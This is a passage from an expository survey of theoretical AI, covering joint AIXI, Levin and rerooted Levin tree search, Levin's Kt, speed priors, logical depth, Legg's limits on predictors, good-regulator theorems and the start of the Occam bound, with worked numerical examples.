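Wyeth and Hutter examine whether AIXI can be repaired by letting it treat its own actions as part of the world. Their "joint AIXI" predicts actions and observations together, as one sequence drawn from the universal prior. They test it on an environment that returns each action bit as the reward. For some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI assigns to the correct sequence of rewards falls to zero, so it fails to learn this simple rule. Rescaling the predictions so that the probabilities of the next symbol add up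 to 1 fixes this for every deterministic environment.

The failure depends on an adversary choosing the actions. Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such actions itself, so they have not shown that it would behave badly in practice. They prefer another repair, which gives both the agent and its environments access to a "reflective oracle", a device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. The agent can then treat other agents like itself as possible parts of the world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that ordinary AIXI can't do this because it considers only environments that a program can at least approximate from below, and an environment that contains a second AIXI is not one of them. The version with the oracle still assumes unlimited computing power, so it does not replace AIXItl's guarantee.

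### How learning shortens the search

Both Levin search and AIXItl start every search from nothing. In 1985 Solomonoff proposed that a searcher should keep its old solutions, so that a new program can refer to them instead of spelling them out. Suppose a 100-bit solver consists of five routines of 20 bits each, and the searcher already has all five in a library of 16. Four bits are enough to pick one routine from the library, so the solver can be written in about 20 bits. If the solver runs in one microsecond, the time bound on Levin search drops from 4 × 10^16 years to one second.

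The information is now in the library, which takes up 16 × 20 = 320 bits. These bits count towards the size of an agent that has the library from the start. Learning in this sense uses more storage to save time.

Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, turn this exchange into a theorem. Let h be the solution to a new task and D the data from earlier ones. For tasks with checkable answers, the greatest possible speed-up from D satisfies

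log₂(speed-up) = K(h) − K(h | D),

up to small terms, where K(h | D) is the length of the shortest program that outputs h when given D. In the library example, this is 100 − 20 = 80 bits, for a speed-up of 2^80. The theorem also works in the other direction, since any system that achieves this speed-up must have taken in at least 80 bits from the data.

A size limit therefore also limits an agent's speedup over a blank search. A program of *l* bits can't contain much more than *l* bits of information about a solution, so an agent that starts with such a program can be at most about 2^*l* times faster, unless it stores more as it runs. Achille and Soatto recommend that a solver take in as much information from its training data as possible, including facts of no use in training, because those facts may help with a later task. In the version published in 2026, they add the condition that the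 model must be able to store and retrieve what it takes in.

They also prove that if a process whose shortest program is K bits long generates both the data and the new task, the speed-up is at most 2^K. They conclude that learning helps most when the source is complex, contrary to the usual view that simple sources are the easiest to learn from. But a complex source doesn't guarantee a large speed-up, because its tasks may have nothing in common for the searcher to reuse.

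Achille and Soatto estimate how the gain grows with the amount of data by assuming that the information two stretches of text share grows as a power β of their length, which is a conjecture about human writing. For a solution of T steps and n tokens (word fragments) of training data, the gain is then T^β − βT/n^(1−β) bits. With β = 0.5 and T = 10,000, the gain is about 84 bits for 100,000 tokens and about 95 bits for a million, and it cannot exceed 100 bits with any amount of data.

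The theory covers language models as well as ordinary programs. Because a language model reasons by choosing one token after another at random, Achille and Soatto measure its running time by dividing the length of a line of reasoning by its probability. For example, suppose a machine is searching for an n-bit password that only brute force can find. If it guesses the first k bits, it needs only 2^(n−k) steps for the rest, but its guess is right with probability 2^−k. The ratio is 2^n for every k, so guessing doesn't reduce the running time. Achille and Soatto also show that sampling lines of reasoning until one succeeds can take infinitely long on average, because a single bad line may never end. A good solver keeps several lines open and divides its time among them.

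Achille and Soatto warn that a model with unlimited computing power and a way to check answers doesn't need to learn anything, because it can score perfectly by brute force, without insight. They therefore want to measure success per unit of time.

Jürgen Schmidhuber built Solomonoff's proposal into OOPS, the Optimal Ordered Problem Solver. *The New AI* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes how OOPS stores each successful program permanently, so that new programs can reuse the stored code and change the probabilities of what comes next. Each program gets at most its probability times the total search time. After practising on simpler tasks, OOPS found a program that solves the Towers of Hanoi puzzle for any number of disks n, although the shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine can rewrite any part of itself, including its search procedure, once it has proved that the rewrite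 is worthwhile. If the new version will also rely on proofs in this way, the machine faces the Löbian obstacle from the previous section.

### Levin tree search

Levin tree search, the most practical descendant of Levin search, looks for sequences of moves instead of programs. It explores the positions that can follow from a starting point, such as the states of a sliding-tile puzzle. A policy, usually a trained neural network, guides the search by giving each possible move a probability. The probability π of a position is the product of the probabilities of the moves that lead to it, and its depth d is the number of those moves. At each step, the search expands the position with the lowest d/π, generating the positions one move further on.

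Orseau, Hutter and Lelis (2023) prove in *Levin Tree Search with Context Models* that the search reaches a solution after expanding at most 1 + d/π positions, where d is the solution's depth and π is its probability. Let c be the solution's d/π. The positions whose d/π is at most c form a tree, and each endpoint has a depth of at most c times its probability. The endpoints' probabilities add up to at most 1, so their depths add up to at most c. The tree therefore contains at most c positions besides the starting one.

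If a solution is ten moves deep and the guide gives each correct move a probability of 0.5, the bound is 1 + 10 × 1,024 = 10,241 positions. If the guide gives each correct move a probability of 0.9, the bound is 29. *Policy-Guided Heuristic Search with Guarantees* (2021) proves that this bound is close to the best possible in general, because for any guide and any search method, some problems require expanding nearly as many positions.

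In *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (2018), Levin tree search solved most levels of the box-pushing game Sokoban and expanded far fewer positions than a leading conventional planner. Orseau and colleagues later replaced the neural network that guided the search with a simpler guide that combines many small predictors, each of which looks at one feature of the position. The new version solved every test case of the 24-tile sliding puzzle in a fraction of a second, whereas the neural-network version failed on most of them. It also solved the Rubik's cube in a few hundred expansions, compared with hundreds of thousands for earlier machine-learning methods. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (2026) applies the same search to language models, treating partial lines of reasoning as positions.

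The bound still grows exponentially with depth, because every further move multiplies π by another fraction. Orseau, Hutter and Lelis (2024), in *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search*, reduce this growth by starting a new search from every position the algorithm visits. A "rerooter" divides the time among these searches. Their example is a tree with two choices at each of 100 levels and a single solution at the bottom. A thousand positions at level 50 carry a visible clue, and the solution lies below one of them. Without the clues, a search may have to examine 2^100 endpoints, or about 10^30. Finding all the clues and then searching below each one takes at most about 1,001 × 2^51 positions, or 2 × 10^18. In the best case, *q* well-placed restarts reduce a search of T steps to about *q* times the *q*-th root of T. Ignoring constant factors, four restarts would reduce a trillion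 steps to about 4,000.

That work left open how to build a rerooter. *Structure-Induced Information for Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (Tuero, Buro and colleagues, 2026) builds one that gives more time to searches that start in small, newly reached regions of the problem, and to those that start from positions a neural network judges close to a solution. The paper compares it with plain Levin tree search and with weighted A*, a standard method that relies on estimated distance to the goal. The table gives the average number of expansions per test problem.

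| Task | Levin tree search | With combined rerooter | Weighted A* |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoulderDash (collect diamonds and keys) | 195,451 | 93 | 481 |
| CraftWorld (craft items in the right order) | 306,224 | 1,348 | 1,888 |
| Sokoban | 1,914 | 1,736 | 1,201 |
| Traveling salesman on a grid | 217 | 56 | 180,381 |

Plain Levin tree search solved only 10 of the 100 BoulderDash problems, while the methods in the table solved everything else. The largest gaps are partly due to training. Every method had to learn its guide or its distance estimates from problems it had already solved, and Tuero and colleagues note that methods that did not finish training in the time allowed did much worse in the tests. In Sokoban, where training was not a problem, rerooting reduced expansions by less than a tenth, and weighted A* needed fewer expansions than rerooting did.

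Tuero and colleagues also made BoulderDash harder by filling more of each level with dirt, which is irrelevant to the task but greatly increases the number of possible positions. With 30% dirt, an earlier method that generates explicit subgoals solved only 11 of 10,000 training problems before it ran out of time. With 50% dirt, the combined rerooter solved 9,990 of 10,000, using about five times as many expansions as with 10%.

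## Counting running time as well as length

Levin search gives shorter programs more of its time, so how soon it finds a program depends on both the program's length and its running time. A limit on length doesn't limit running time, and it restricts an agent much less than one might expect.

### What a short program can do with unlimited time

As Sunehag points out, when a task comes with a test for correct answers, a program of constant length can search all the candidates. For example, if a safe has a 256-bit key and a device reports whether a proposed key is right, a program of a few hundred bits can try every key in order. Nearly the same program works for a key of a million bits.

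The program for the 256-bit key may need 4 × 10^60 years at a billion keys a second, but a size limit does not count running time. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, conclude that Kolmogorov complexity alone is not an adequate basis for a theory of efficient learning. Some of its basic properties also fail once time is limited. For example, two objects always contain about the same amount of information about each other when time is unlimited, but they may not when it is limited. Multiplying two large primes is quick, but recovering them from their product can take far longer.

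### One score for length and time

Levin's measure Kt adds the two costs. For a string x,

Kt(x) = the smallest value of l(p) + log₂ t(p), over all programs p that output x,

where l(p) is the program's length in bits and t(p) is the number of steps it takes. Say a slow program produces x from 1,000 bits in 2^40 steps, and a fast one produces it from 1,030 bits in 2^5 steps, not counting the time to read the program. The slow program scores 1,040 and the fast one 1,035, so the fast program wins despite its extra length. One bit of length costs as much as one doubling of time. Here 30 extra bits make the program 2^35, or 34 billion, times faster.

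Unlike length alone, Kt also counts the time a program spends searching for information. Searching for the key to the safe can add up to 256 doublings of running time, each counted as one bit, while storing the key adds 256 bits to the program's length.

Kt is also computable, unlike K. Levin search without the checking step produces every string with a Kt of at most k in about 2^(k+1) steps, as Schmidhuber notes in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*. For a Kt of 1,035, that is still far too many steps to run in practice.

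Because Kt counts only the logarithm of running time, even a very long run adds little to the score. A program that had run at a billion steps a second since the Big Bang would have taken about 2^88.5 steps, which adds only 88.5. It would still score lower than any program 100 bits longer, even one that finished at once. A program with a low Kt may therefore be too slow to use.

### The speed prior

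Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, proposed an alternative to Solomonoff's universal prior that takes running time into account. The following procedure generates it:

1. Toss a coin until it lands heads. If this takes i tosses, set a time allowance of 2^i steps.
2. Run the reference machine step by step. Whenever it asks for the next bit of its program, toss the coin to choose the bit, and halve the allowance.
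3. Stop when the number of steps taken exceeds the allowance.

The speed prior of x is the probability that the output starts with x. Suppose a 10-bit program needs 100 steps. The coin tosses produce its ten bits with probability 2^−10. Each bit also halves the allowance, so the program finishes only if the allowance started at 102,400 or more. That requires at least 17 tosses in the first step of the procedure, which has probability 2^−16. The program therefore adds 2^−26 to the probability of its output, compared with 2^−10 under the universal prior.

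*Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) shows that the procedure gives a program of length l and running time t a weight of about 2^(−2l)/t. Length counts twice because each extra bit must come up right by chance and also halves the time the program is allowed. The paper calls this prior S_Fast and proposes a variant, S_Kt, with weights of 2^(−l)/t, which match the scores in Kt. The table gives the penalties, in bits, for the two programs above. Each additional bit halves a program's weight.

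| Prior | Cost in bits | Slow program | Fast program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal prior | length | 1,000 | 1,030 |
| S_Kt | length + log₂ time | 1,040 | 1,035 |
| S_Fast | 2 × length + log₂ time | 2,040 | 2,065 |

S_Kt gives the fast program 32 times as much weight as the slow one. Schmidhuber's original speed prior gives the slow program about 34 million times as much weight as the fast one, so it favors speed less than its name suggests. Under both priors, however, if some program prints the first n bits of an endless sequence in f(n) steps, then programs whose running time grows faster than f(n) contribute a share of the total that shrinks to zero as n increases.

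### How well speed priors predict

Filan and colleagues proved the first general bounds on prediction with a speed prior. Their predictor sees a sequence one bit at a time, guesses the next bit, and loses up to 1 point for a wrong guess. They compare it with an informed predictor that knows the true probabilities. If the informed predictor expects to lose L points over n bits, the predictor based on S_Kt expects to lose at most

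2D + 2√(L × D)

points more, where D grows no faster than the logarithm of n. If L is 100,000 over a million bits and D is 10, the extra loss is at most 20 + 2 × 1,000 = 2,020 points.

When a program generates the sequence without any randomness, L is zero and the bound is 2D. For a sequence that the slow program above prints in 2^40 steps, the bound is about 1,440 wrong guesses. If a longer stretch takes a thousand times as many steps, the bound rises by only 14.

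The result covers every environment whose probabilities are "estimable in polynomial time", meaning that some program can calculate the probability of any sequence, up to a constant factor, in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the sequence's length. Nobody has to choose the power in advance. Solomonoff's predictor covers all computable environments, with bounds better by a logarithmic factor, but it cannot be computed.

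For S_Fast, Filan and colleagues prove a similar bound only for sequences without randomness. Because S_Fast counts length twice, their argument guarantees only that it assigns a sequence at least about the square of its true probability. A run of n coin tosses has probability 2^−n, but S_Fast is guaranteed to assign it only about 2^−2n, so the resulting bound on the loss grows in proportion to n. They suspect that D has no logarithmic bound here. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also reports no known results of this kind for S_Fast, but proves that the forecasts of S_Kt converge to the true probabilities when averaged over time.

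S_Kt has the better guarantee, but it is much harder to compute. The table gives upper bounds on the time needed for a close approximation.

| Prior | Any sequence of n bits | Sequence that some program prints in polynomial time |
|---|---|---|
| S_Fast | exponential in n | polynomial in n |
| S_Kt | doubly exponential in n | exponential in n |

Ignoring smaller factors, these bounds allow about 2^40 steps for an arbitrary 20-bit sequence under S_Fast and about 2^1,000,000 under S_Kt. Even the polynomial entry can be very large, because it includes a constant factor of 2^(2l), where l is the length of the program that prints the sequence. For a 1,000-bit program, that factor is 2^2,000.

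Neither prior has an approximation that always runs in polynomial time. If one existed, a program could use it to generate a sequence by always choosing the bit with the lower predicted probability. This program would also run in polynomial time, so the loss bound would permit only a logarithmic number of errors on its sequence, but the predictor would get every bit wrong. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) makes a speed prior easier to compute by fixing the program length and cutting off the running time, but gives up the guarantee of convergence.

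### What the guarantees assume about the world

These guarantees require a world whose probabilities are easy to calculate, which is a stronger condition than being easy to simulate. For example, a cipher can quickly stretch a random key into a much longer sequence. But calculating the probability of a given sequence means working out which keys produce it, and a good cipher makes that infeasible when the keys are long.

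Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *Learning with Simulators*, assume only that the world is easy to simulate, but their learner has the narrower task of predicting labels for data points, not the points themselves. It sees the points one at a time, guesses a yes-or-no label for each, and then learns the correct label. The points may depend on one another in complicated ways, but a fixed rule from a known class determines the labels. One algorithm works for every process that can generate its data within a given polynomial time limit, and the fraction of its guesses that are wrong approaches zero. The rate depends on the process's time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that simulates it within the time limit. The algorithm's running time grows exponentially with the complexity of the class of rules.

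Voitovych and colleagues justify their assumption with the extended Church–Turing thesis, the belief that computers can efficiently simulate any natural process. Schmidhuber makes the stronger assumption that the universe is the output of a deterministic computation, with a history drawn from the speed prior. He therefore predicts that radioactive decay only looks random, that large quantum computers will not work well, and that the universe has at most a 2^−n chance of lasting 2^n times as long as it has so far. A large quantum computer that worked well would be evidence against this use of the speed prior, but it would not affect the theorems about sequences that fast programs generate.

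### Logical depth

Kt trades length against time at a fixed rate, whereas Charles Bennett's logical depth keeps them separate. In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), Bennett treats an object's shortest program as its most plausible explanation, and the program's running time as the duration of the object's most plausible history. An object has depth d with s bits of significance if every program that produces it in fewer than d steps can be compressed by at least s bits. Bennett regards these s bits as the ad hoc assumptions an explanation needs if it claims that the object arose quickly.

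*Depth as Randomness Deficiency* (2008) gives a version of the definition that is easier to apply. It defines the depth of x as the least running time among programs that output x and are at most b bits longer than the shortest such program. If the slow program above is the shortest for x, and every faster program has at least 1,030 bits, then x has a depth of 2^40 steps for any b up to 29. At b = 30 the depth falls to 2^5 steps or less.

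A random string is shallow, because its shortest program just contains the string and prints it. A row of 9s is shallow too. A deep object has a short description but takes a long time to compute from it.

Under Bennett's "slow growth law", a fast process cannot turn shallow objects into deep ones, except with low probability. A flask of sterile nutrients will not quickly turn into a bacterial culture by itself, but a single bacterium can start the culture because it already carries the results of a long evolution. Likewise, an agent with little time per action can quickly produce something deep only if its program, memory or observations already contain the results of a long computation.

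Depth can be extremely sensitive to the choice of b. In *On Logical Depth and the Running Time of Shortest Programs*, Antunes, Souto and Vitányi (2013) construct a sequence of ever longer strings whose depth grows faster than any computable function. If b is raised by just one bit for each string, the depth grows only at a computable rate. Bennett notes that one can prove, with exponential effort, that an object is deep, but not that it is shallow.

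### Work, hints and grasp

Sunehag extends logical depth to systems that start with stored information, and measures what such a system can do with a given amount of work and a hint of limited length. *Least work* is the least computation needed to reach a given level of performance with a hint of at most λ bits. *Work-bounded complexity* is the length of the shortest hint that lets the system reach that level within a work budget w. A system's *grasp* is the range of levels it can reach at each work budget for a fixed hint length.

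In Sunehag's example, a procedure looks for an unknown string of n bits and has a test that accepts only that string. The hint consists of the string's first few bits. The procedure tries every string that starts with the hint, in order. If the target is all 1s, it comes last, so a hint of λ bits leaves 2^(n−λ) tests. To finish within w tests, the procedure needs a hint of

n − ⌊log₂ w⌋ bits,

where the brackets mean rounding down. For n = 40, it needs 31 bits to finish within a thousand tests, 21 bits for a million, and none for 2^40, or about a trillion. Each bit of the hint halves the work, which is the same exchange rate as in Kt. These figures apply only to this procedure, and another method might be faster.

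Some short programs are also fast. Sunehag describes a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1. At every step, each cell adds its right-hand neighbor's value to its own, and 1 + 1 counts as 0. A program that simulates every step needs 524,800 updates to work out one cell's value after 1,024 steps. But most of the terms cancel, so the answer is the cell's original value plus that of the cell 1,024 places to its right. A program of fixed length can use this shortcut for any number of steps that is a power of two.

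Grasp also distinguishes between systems that can reach the same answers. A system that solves a problem in 10% of its attempts needs 22 attempts for a 90% chance of success, while one that solves it in 40% needs 5. Sunehag calls success through large amounts of work "grind". One of the paper's examples is a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, which took roughly 10,000 OpenAI agents 88 hours. In Sunehag's terms, the proof improves mathematicians' grasp only if its ideas save them work on related problems.

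### Chess endgame tables

An endgame table lists whether each chess position with only a few pieces left is a win, a draw or a loss. For king, rook and pawn against king and rook, there are at most 64^5 ways to place the five pieces and two players who could move next, or about 2.1 billion positions. At two bits each, the table takes up about 537 megabytes. A program that contains the rules of chess and works backwards from the final positions can generate the whole table, and might fit in 10 kilobytes. The table has a short description, but Sunehag points out that computing it takes a great deal of work.

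An agent with the short program has to do this work before it can rely on the answers, while an agent with the table only has to look them up. Storing the table is never justified under Kt. If the short program takes 2^45 steps, it scores about 80,000 + 45, whereas the table alone adds more than 4 billion to a program's score. But Kt scores a program for producing one output once, and a chess player has to choose moves repeatedly under a time limit. Neither method works if the agent must start with a 10-kilobyte program and make its first move within a second. An agent with time to prepare and space to store the results can use the short program to build the table before play begins.

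### Limiting both

Limiting both a program's length and its running time makes it possible to prove that some tasks are out of reach. If only length is limited, a short program can open a safe by trying every key, and if only time is limited, there is always a program that already contains the safe's key and opens it at once.

Suppose programs are limited to *l* bits and *t* steps, and the device answers only yes or no. Until it succeeds, each program tries a fixed series of at most *t* keys. There are fewer than 2^(*l*+1) programs, so together they can open fewer than 2^(*l*+1) × *t* of the 2^256 possible safes. For *l* = 200 and *t* = 2^40, that is fewer than 2^241 safes, or fewer than one safe in 32,768. No program within these limits can open any of the others.

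Limiting both length and running time also makes it possible to run every candidate program, as AIXItl does, and find the best one for any task with a computable score. For the limits above, this could take about 2^241 steps.

The proof about the safe requires *t* to cover the agent's whole run. If *t* applies to each action separately, an agent that can remember which keys it has tried can continue the search from one action to the next and will eventually open every safe.

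## What no small program can predict

Legg proved in 2006 that for every predictor, there is a sequence on which all its guesses are wrong, and that this sequence can be printed by a program hardly longer than the predictor. Extra time, storage or data doesn't change this. By contrast, a short program with unlimited time can open any safe by trying every key.

### Learning to predict a sequence

In Legg's definition, a predictor is a program that reads any finite string of bits and always outputs one bit, its guess at the next. It *learns to predict* an infinite sequence if all its guesses are right from some point on. It may make any finite number of errors first, and nobody has to know when it has made the last one. The complexity of an infinite sequence is the length of the shortest program that prints it.

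Legg considers only sequences that some program can print. Each of these can be predicted by a program slightly longer than the one that prints it. The predictor counts the bits seen so far, runs the printing program until it has produced one more bit than that, and outputs the last bit. The remaining question is how many of these sequences a single predictor can learn.

### Turning a predictor against itself

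For any predictor p, there is a sequence of bits that p gets entirely wrong. The first bit is the opposite of p's guess before it has seen any data, and each later bit is the opposite of p's guess after it has seen all the earlier bits. A program for the sequence needs only a copy of p and a few instructions for running it and flipping its guesses, so the complexity of the sequence is at most K(p) + c, where c is the same for all predictors.

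Suppose a predictor guesses 0 first and then always guesses that the last bit will repeat. The sequence that makes every guess wrong starts with 1. The predictor then guesses 1, so the second bit is 0. It then guesses 0, so the third bit is 1. The result is 101010…, a very simple sequence.

We could repair the predictor by having it continue the alternation whenever all the bits so far alternate. Running the construction again gives 11010101…, and the repaired predictor gets every bit wrong. Each repair makes the predictor a little longer and leaves another, slightly more complex sequence on which it always fails.

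Guessing at random does not help a predictor p much. At each step, the program that prints the sequence can estimate how likely p is to guess 0 or 1 and then print the less likely bit, which keeps p's success rate at about half or below.

The argument is older than Legg's paper. *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (Sterkenburg, 2018) traces it to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who used it against Rudolf Carnap's program of inductive logic. Solomonoff's method can learn every computable sequence only because the method itself is not computable. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) presents the method as an attempt to meet two plausible computability requirements for a universal predictor, and uses a generalization of Putnam's argument to show that the attempt fails.

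### How long a predictor has to be

Suppose p learns every sequence of complexity up to n. It fails on the sequence built to defeat it, so that sequence must have a complexity above n. But the complexity of that sequence is at most K(p) + c. Therefore

K(p) > n − c.

If the instructions for flipping a predictor's answers take 200 bits, a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to 10,000 bits must itself have a complexity of more than 9,800 bits.

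Legg also proves that a predictor of about n + 2 log₂ n bits is enough to eventually predict any infinite sequence printed by a program of at most n bits. Some programs of this size print forever, while others stop or get stuck, and no general method can separate them. The predictor instead stores the number of programs that print forever, h. To predict the next bit after seeing k bits, it runs all the programs in parallel until h of them have printed k + 1 bits. From those h, it picks one whose first k bits match the data, using a fixed order to break ties, and predicts that program's next bit. Once k is large enough, only the programs that print forever get that far, and the data have ruled out every one that prints a different sequence, so the predictor is always right from then on.

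For n = 10,000, storing h takes about 10,028 bits, and the rest of the predictor has a fixed size. But nobody can count on finding h, because if a short program could calculate h for every n, that program could replace the stored number and make the predictor much shorter than the lower bound allows.

Legg also shows that some sequences of moderate complexity have no short predictor of their own. One such sequence is built to defeat a predictor that always follows whichever program shorter than n bits has made the fewest errors so far. The program being followed is wrong at every step, so the error count of every program shorter than n bits grows without limit. None of them ever learns the sequence, although its complexity is only about n plus a term on the order of log n.

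### Limits on time and memory

The lower bound still holds under limits on time and memory because flipping a bit adds almost nothing to either. If p takes one second per guess, the program that defeats p by flipping its guesses takes about one second per bit. So a predictor limited to one second per guess must be about n bits long to learn every sequence that an n-bit program can print at about that speed. The same reasoning applies to memory.

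The bound no longer holds if the sequence has a time limit but the predictor does not. Legg describes a predictor of fixed size that learns every sequence for which some program prints the n-th bit within 2^n steps, for all large n. After seeing n bits, the predictor runs every program of at most n bits for 2^(n+1) steps and predicts the next bit printed by the first program whose output matches the bits seen so far. After 50 bits, one prediction takes about 2^102 steps, or 160 trillion years at a billion steps a second.

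Therefore, if a sequence requires a long predictor even when time is unlimited, no program can print that sequence at any reasonable speed. Legg calls such sequences practically impossible to compute. An agent is unlikely to encounter one in a world that computers can simulate efficiently. In such a world, the length of the agent's program matters mainly because the agent doesn't have exponentially more computing time than it takes to simulate the world.

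### Predictors that no proof can certify

Legg's other main theorem limits what can be proved about predictors. For any consistent formal system rich enough to express claims of the form "p learns every sequence of complexity up to n", there is a number m such that the system can't prove any true claim of this form when n is greater than m.

The proof resembles Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. A program can search through all the proofs in the system and output the first predictor that some proof certifies for a given n. If the system's rules and the search take 900 bits, and writing down n = 2,000 takes about 22 more, any predictor the search outputs has a complexity of at most about 922 bits. With c = 200, the lower bound requires a complexity of more than 1,800 bits, so the search must run forever without finding a proof. Legg estimates that m is on the order of 1,000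 for reasonable choices of formal system and reference machine.

The theorem still allows a formal system to prove that these predictors exist for every n, because the construction with h always works. But beyond some n, the system can't prove that any specific program is one. Someone might also build such a predictor without being able to prove that it is one. A stronger system can reach a higher n, for instance by taking the correct value of h as an axiom, but that axiom is nearly as long as the predictor it certifies. Narrower claims remain provable, such as the one about sequences that a program can print within 2^n steps.

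Legg concludes that researchers can't discover very powerful predictors through mathematics, and that work on them must at some point become mainly experimental. But experiments can't prove that a predictor is powerful either, because it may still learn a sequence after a million errors or fail after years without one.

### Small predictors with large memories

The lower bound applies to a predictor that must learn *every* sequence up to some complexity. A small predictor can still learn many sequences far more complex than itself. For example, a predictor that always guesses 0 learns any sequence that is all 0s from some point on, however complex its beginning.

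Suppose a sequence repeats the same million coin tosses forever. Its complexity is about a million bits, and cutting off the beginning doesn't reduce this by much. A predictor of perhaps a few hundred bytes can look for the shortest repeating pattern that fits the data and continue it. It gets about half of the first million bits wrong, but after two full rounds it makes no more errors. Its program stays the same length, and the million bits are now in its working memory.

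Small predictors fail when they need information that they can't get by watching the sequence. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) quantifies the value of such information by comparing predictors with Solomonoff's method, given everything already known at the start. The paper proves that another predictor can do better than this method only to the extent that its code contains further information about the data, and that no algorithm can generate this information. In the example, a program that already contains the million tosses can predict the first round perfectly, but it must be about a million bits long. If we measure each predictor's loss by how many bits it would need to encode the data, a 1,000-bit program can never be ahead of Solomonoff's method by much more than 1,000 bits.

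### From predicting to acting

Legg extends both theorems to agents that learn from rewards, because such agents have to predict which actions will be rewarded. The construction with flipped answers also works here. For any policy that a program can carry out, there is an environment that runs a copy of the program and gives a reward only for the opposite action. The policy never gets a reward, although an agent that always did the opposite would get one every time. This environment is only slightly more complex than the policy, and it works without access to the agent's code.

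Other researchers have studied what an agent must contain to succeed. In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby argued that anything that regulates a system well must be a model of that system. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) points out that Conant and Ashby's proof covers only regulators that are not unnecessarily complex.

Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, restates the claim in terms of program length. A world W and a regulator R are deterministic programs that interact for a fixed number of steps, with no outside noise, and each is the shortest program for what it does. The regulator is good if it makes the world's output simpler. Let Δ be the complexity of the output with the regulator switched off minus its complexity with the regulator on. Ruffini says that R contains a model of W if the two share information, which he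 measures by

M = K(W) + K(R) − K(W, R),

the number of bits saved by describing them together. He gives each pair of programs a prior probability based on the universal prior, and proves that after someone observes the output, the probability of a pair is at most

C × 2^M × 2^−Δ, for some constant C.

Suppose a record of a room's temperature takes 5,000 bits to describe with the thermostat off and 1,000 bits with it on, so Δ is 4,000. If the thermostat and the room share 100 bits of information, the pair's probability is at most C × 2^−3,900. Ruffini concludes that when Δ is large, the regulator is exponentially unlikely to carry little information about its world.

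The inequality is correct, but that conclusion doesn't follow from it. Ruffini notes that a sharper version includes another factor of 2^−K(R). A regulator can't share more information than it contains, so M is at most about K(R). The sharper bound is then at most about C × 2^−Δ, even for a regulator that shares as much as possible. The low probability comes from the complexity of the world and applies to every regulator of that world.

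For example, imagine a machine that prints a million stored random bits. If someone holds down a button, it prints only 0s instead. A regulator that holds the button down needs only a few bytes, so it shares at most that much information with the machine, yet it reduces the complexity of the output by about a million bits. A small agent can therefore have a very large effect on a complex world that it knows almost nothing about, if the world has a convenient control.

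Virgo and colleagues prove a version that holds for every good regulator by asking less of a model. In their setting, which is also deterministic, a regulator is good if it and its environment can stay within a set of acceptable states forever, given a suitable start. An observer can then treat each internal state of the regulator as a belief about which states the environment might be in, and these beliefs change consistently as observations arrive. But the beliefs may be trivial. A doorstop has only one internal state, so its "belief" about the door never changes. (Theorems about agents that achieve many different goals come closer to showing that a substantial model exists.)

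### Capacity and continual adaptation

A limit on the length of a predictor's initial program doesn't limit how much it can later store, so a predictor with a short program can still store a million bits. In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) study agents whose storage can't grow indefinitely. Their agent is an automaton inside a larger computation, such as a patch of cells in the Game of Life. They assume that the environment can run any algorithm, has unlimited room, and updates every cell by the same local rule. The agent occupies a finite region, so it has finitely many internal states and can't produce every behavior.

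They measure adaptation by what they call interactivity:

K(future behavior) − K(future behavior, given past behavior).

An agent has high interactivity only if its future is complex but predictable from its past. An agent that always outputs 0 scores about zero because its future is simple, and so does one that outputs endless coin tosses, because its past doesn't help predict its future. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the highest interactivity an agent can reach is at most its capacity plus a constant, and at least some fixed fraction of its capacity, minus a constant. They also prove that an agent that stops learning falls short of the maximum.

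The proof of the upper limit assumes that the agent generates all of its behavior, but the definition of behavior also includes observations. If the environment keeps showing an agent the same million coin tosses, the formula gives a score of about a million, even if the agent has almost no memory and ignores them. The limit is therefore reliable only when observations add little information to the behavior.

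A high score doesn't guarantee adaptation, either. An agent that replays a stored string of 1,000 random bits scores about 1,000 without responding to anything. For these automata, "learning" means any change of internal state, so keeping track of the position in the string counts as learning. Lewandowski and colleagues describe the link between interactivity and adaptation as a speculative thesis.

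Nobody can compute K, so the experiments use a different, more demanding measure. It compares the errors of a predictor that keeps learning with those of a copy frozen at the current moment. A fixed recording eventually scores zero, because further learning brings no improvement once the predictor has learned it. The agents were neural networks that observed only their own actions. Deep linear networks maintained their scores, and adding layers raised them considerably. Networks with a standard nonlinearity, which can represent a much wider range of policies, collapsed to actions with no predictable structure.

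## What short hypotheses guarantee about learning

No short program can learn every sequence, but a short program that has done well on enough data will probably do well on more data of the same kind. There are few short programs, so probably none of them will fit a large sample by luck. The Occam bound makes this argument exact.

### Deriving the Occam bound

A hypothesis here is a program that answers a question about each example. Its loss on each example is a number between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Its training error is its average loss on m examples drawn independently from one source, and its true error is its expected loss on a new example from that source.

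Hoeffding's inequality covers a hypothesis that someone picks before seeing the data. The probability that its true error exceeds its training error on m examples by ε or more is at most e^(−2mε²). For 1,000 examples and ε = 0.05, that is about 0.7%.

A learner picks its hypothesis after seeing the data, so the one it picks is much more likely to fit the data by luck. If 1,024 hypotheses answer ten yes-or-no questions at random, on average one of them gets all ten right, although its true error is a half. The bound therefore has to hold for all hypotheses at once. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities.

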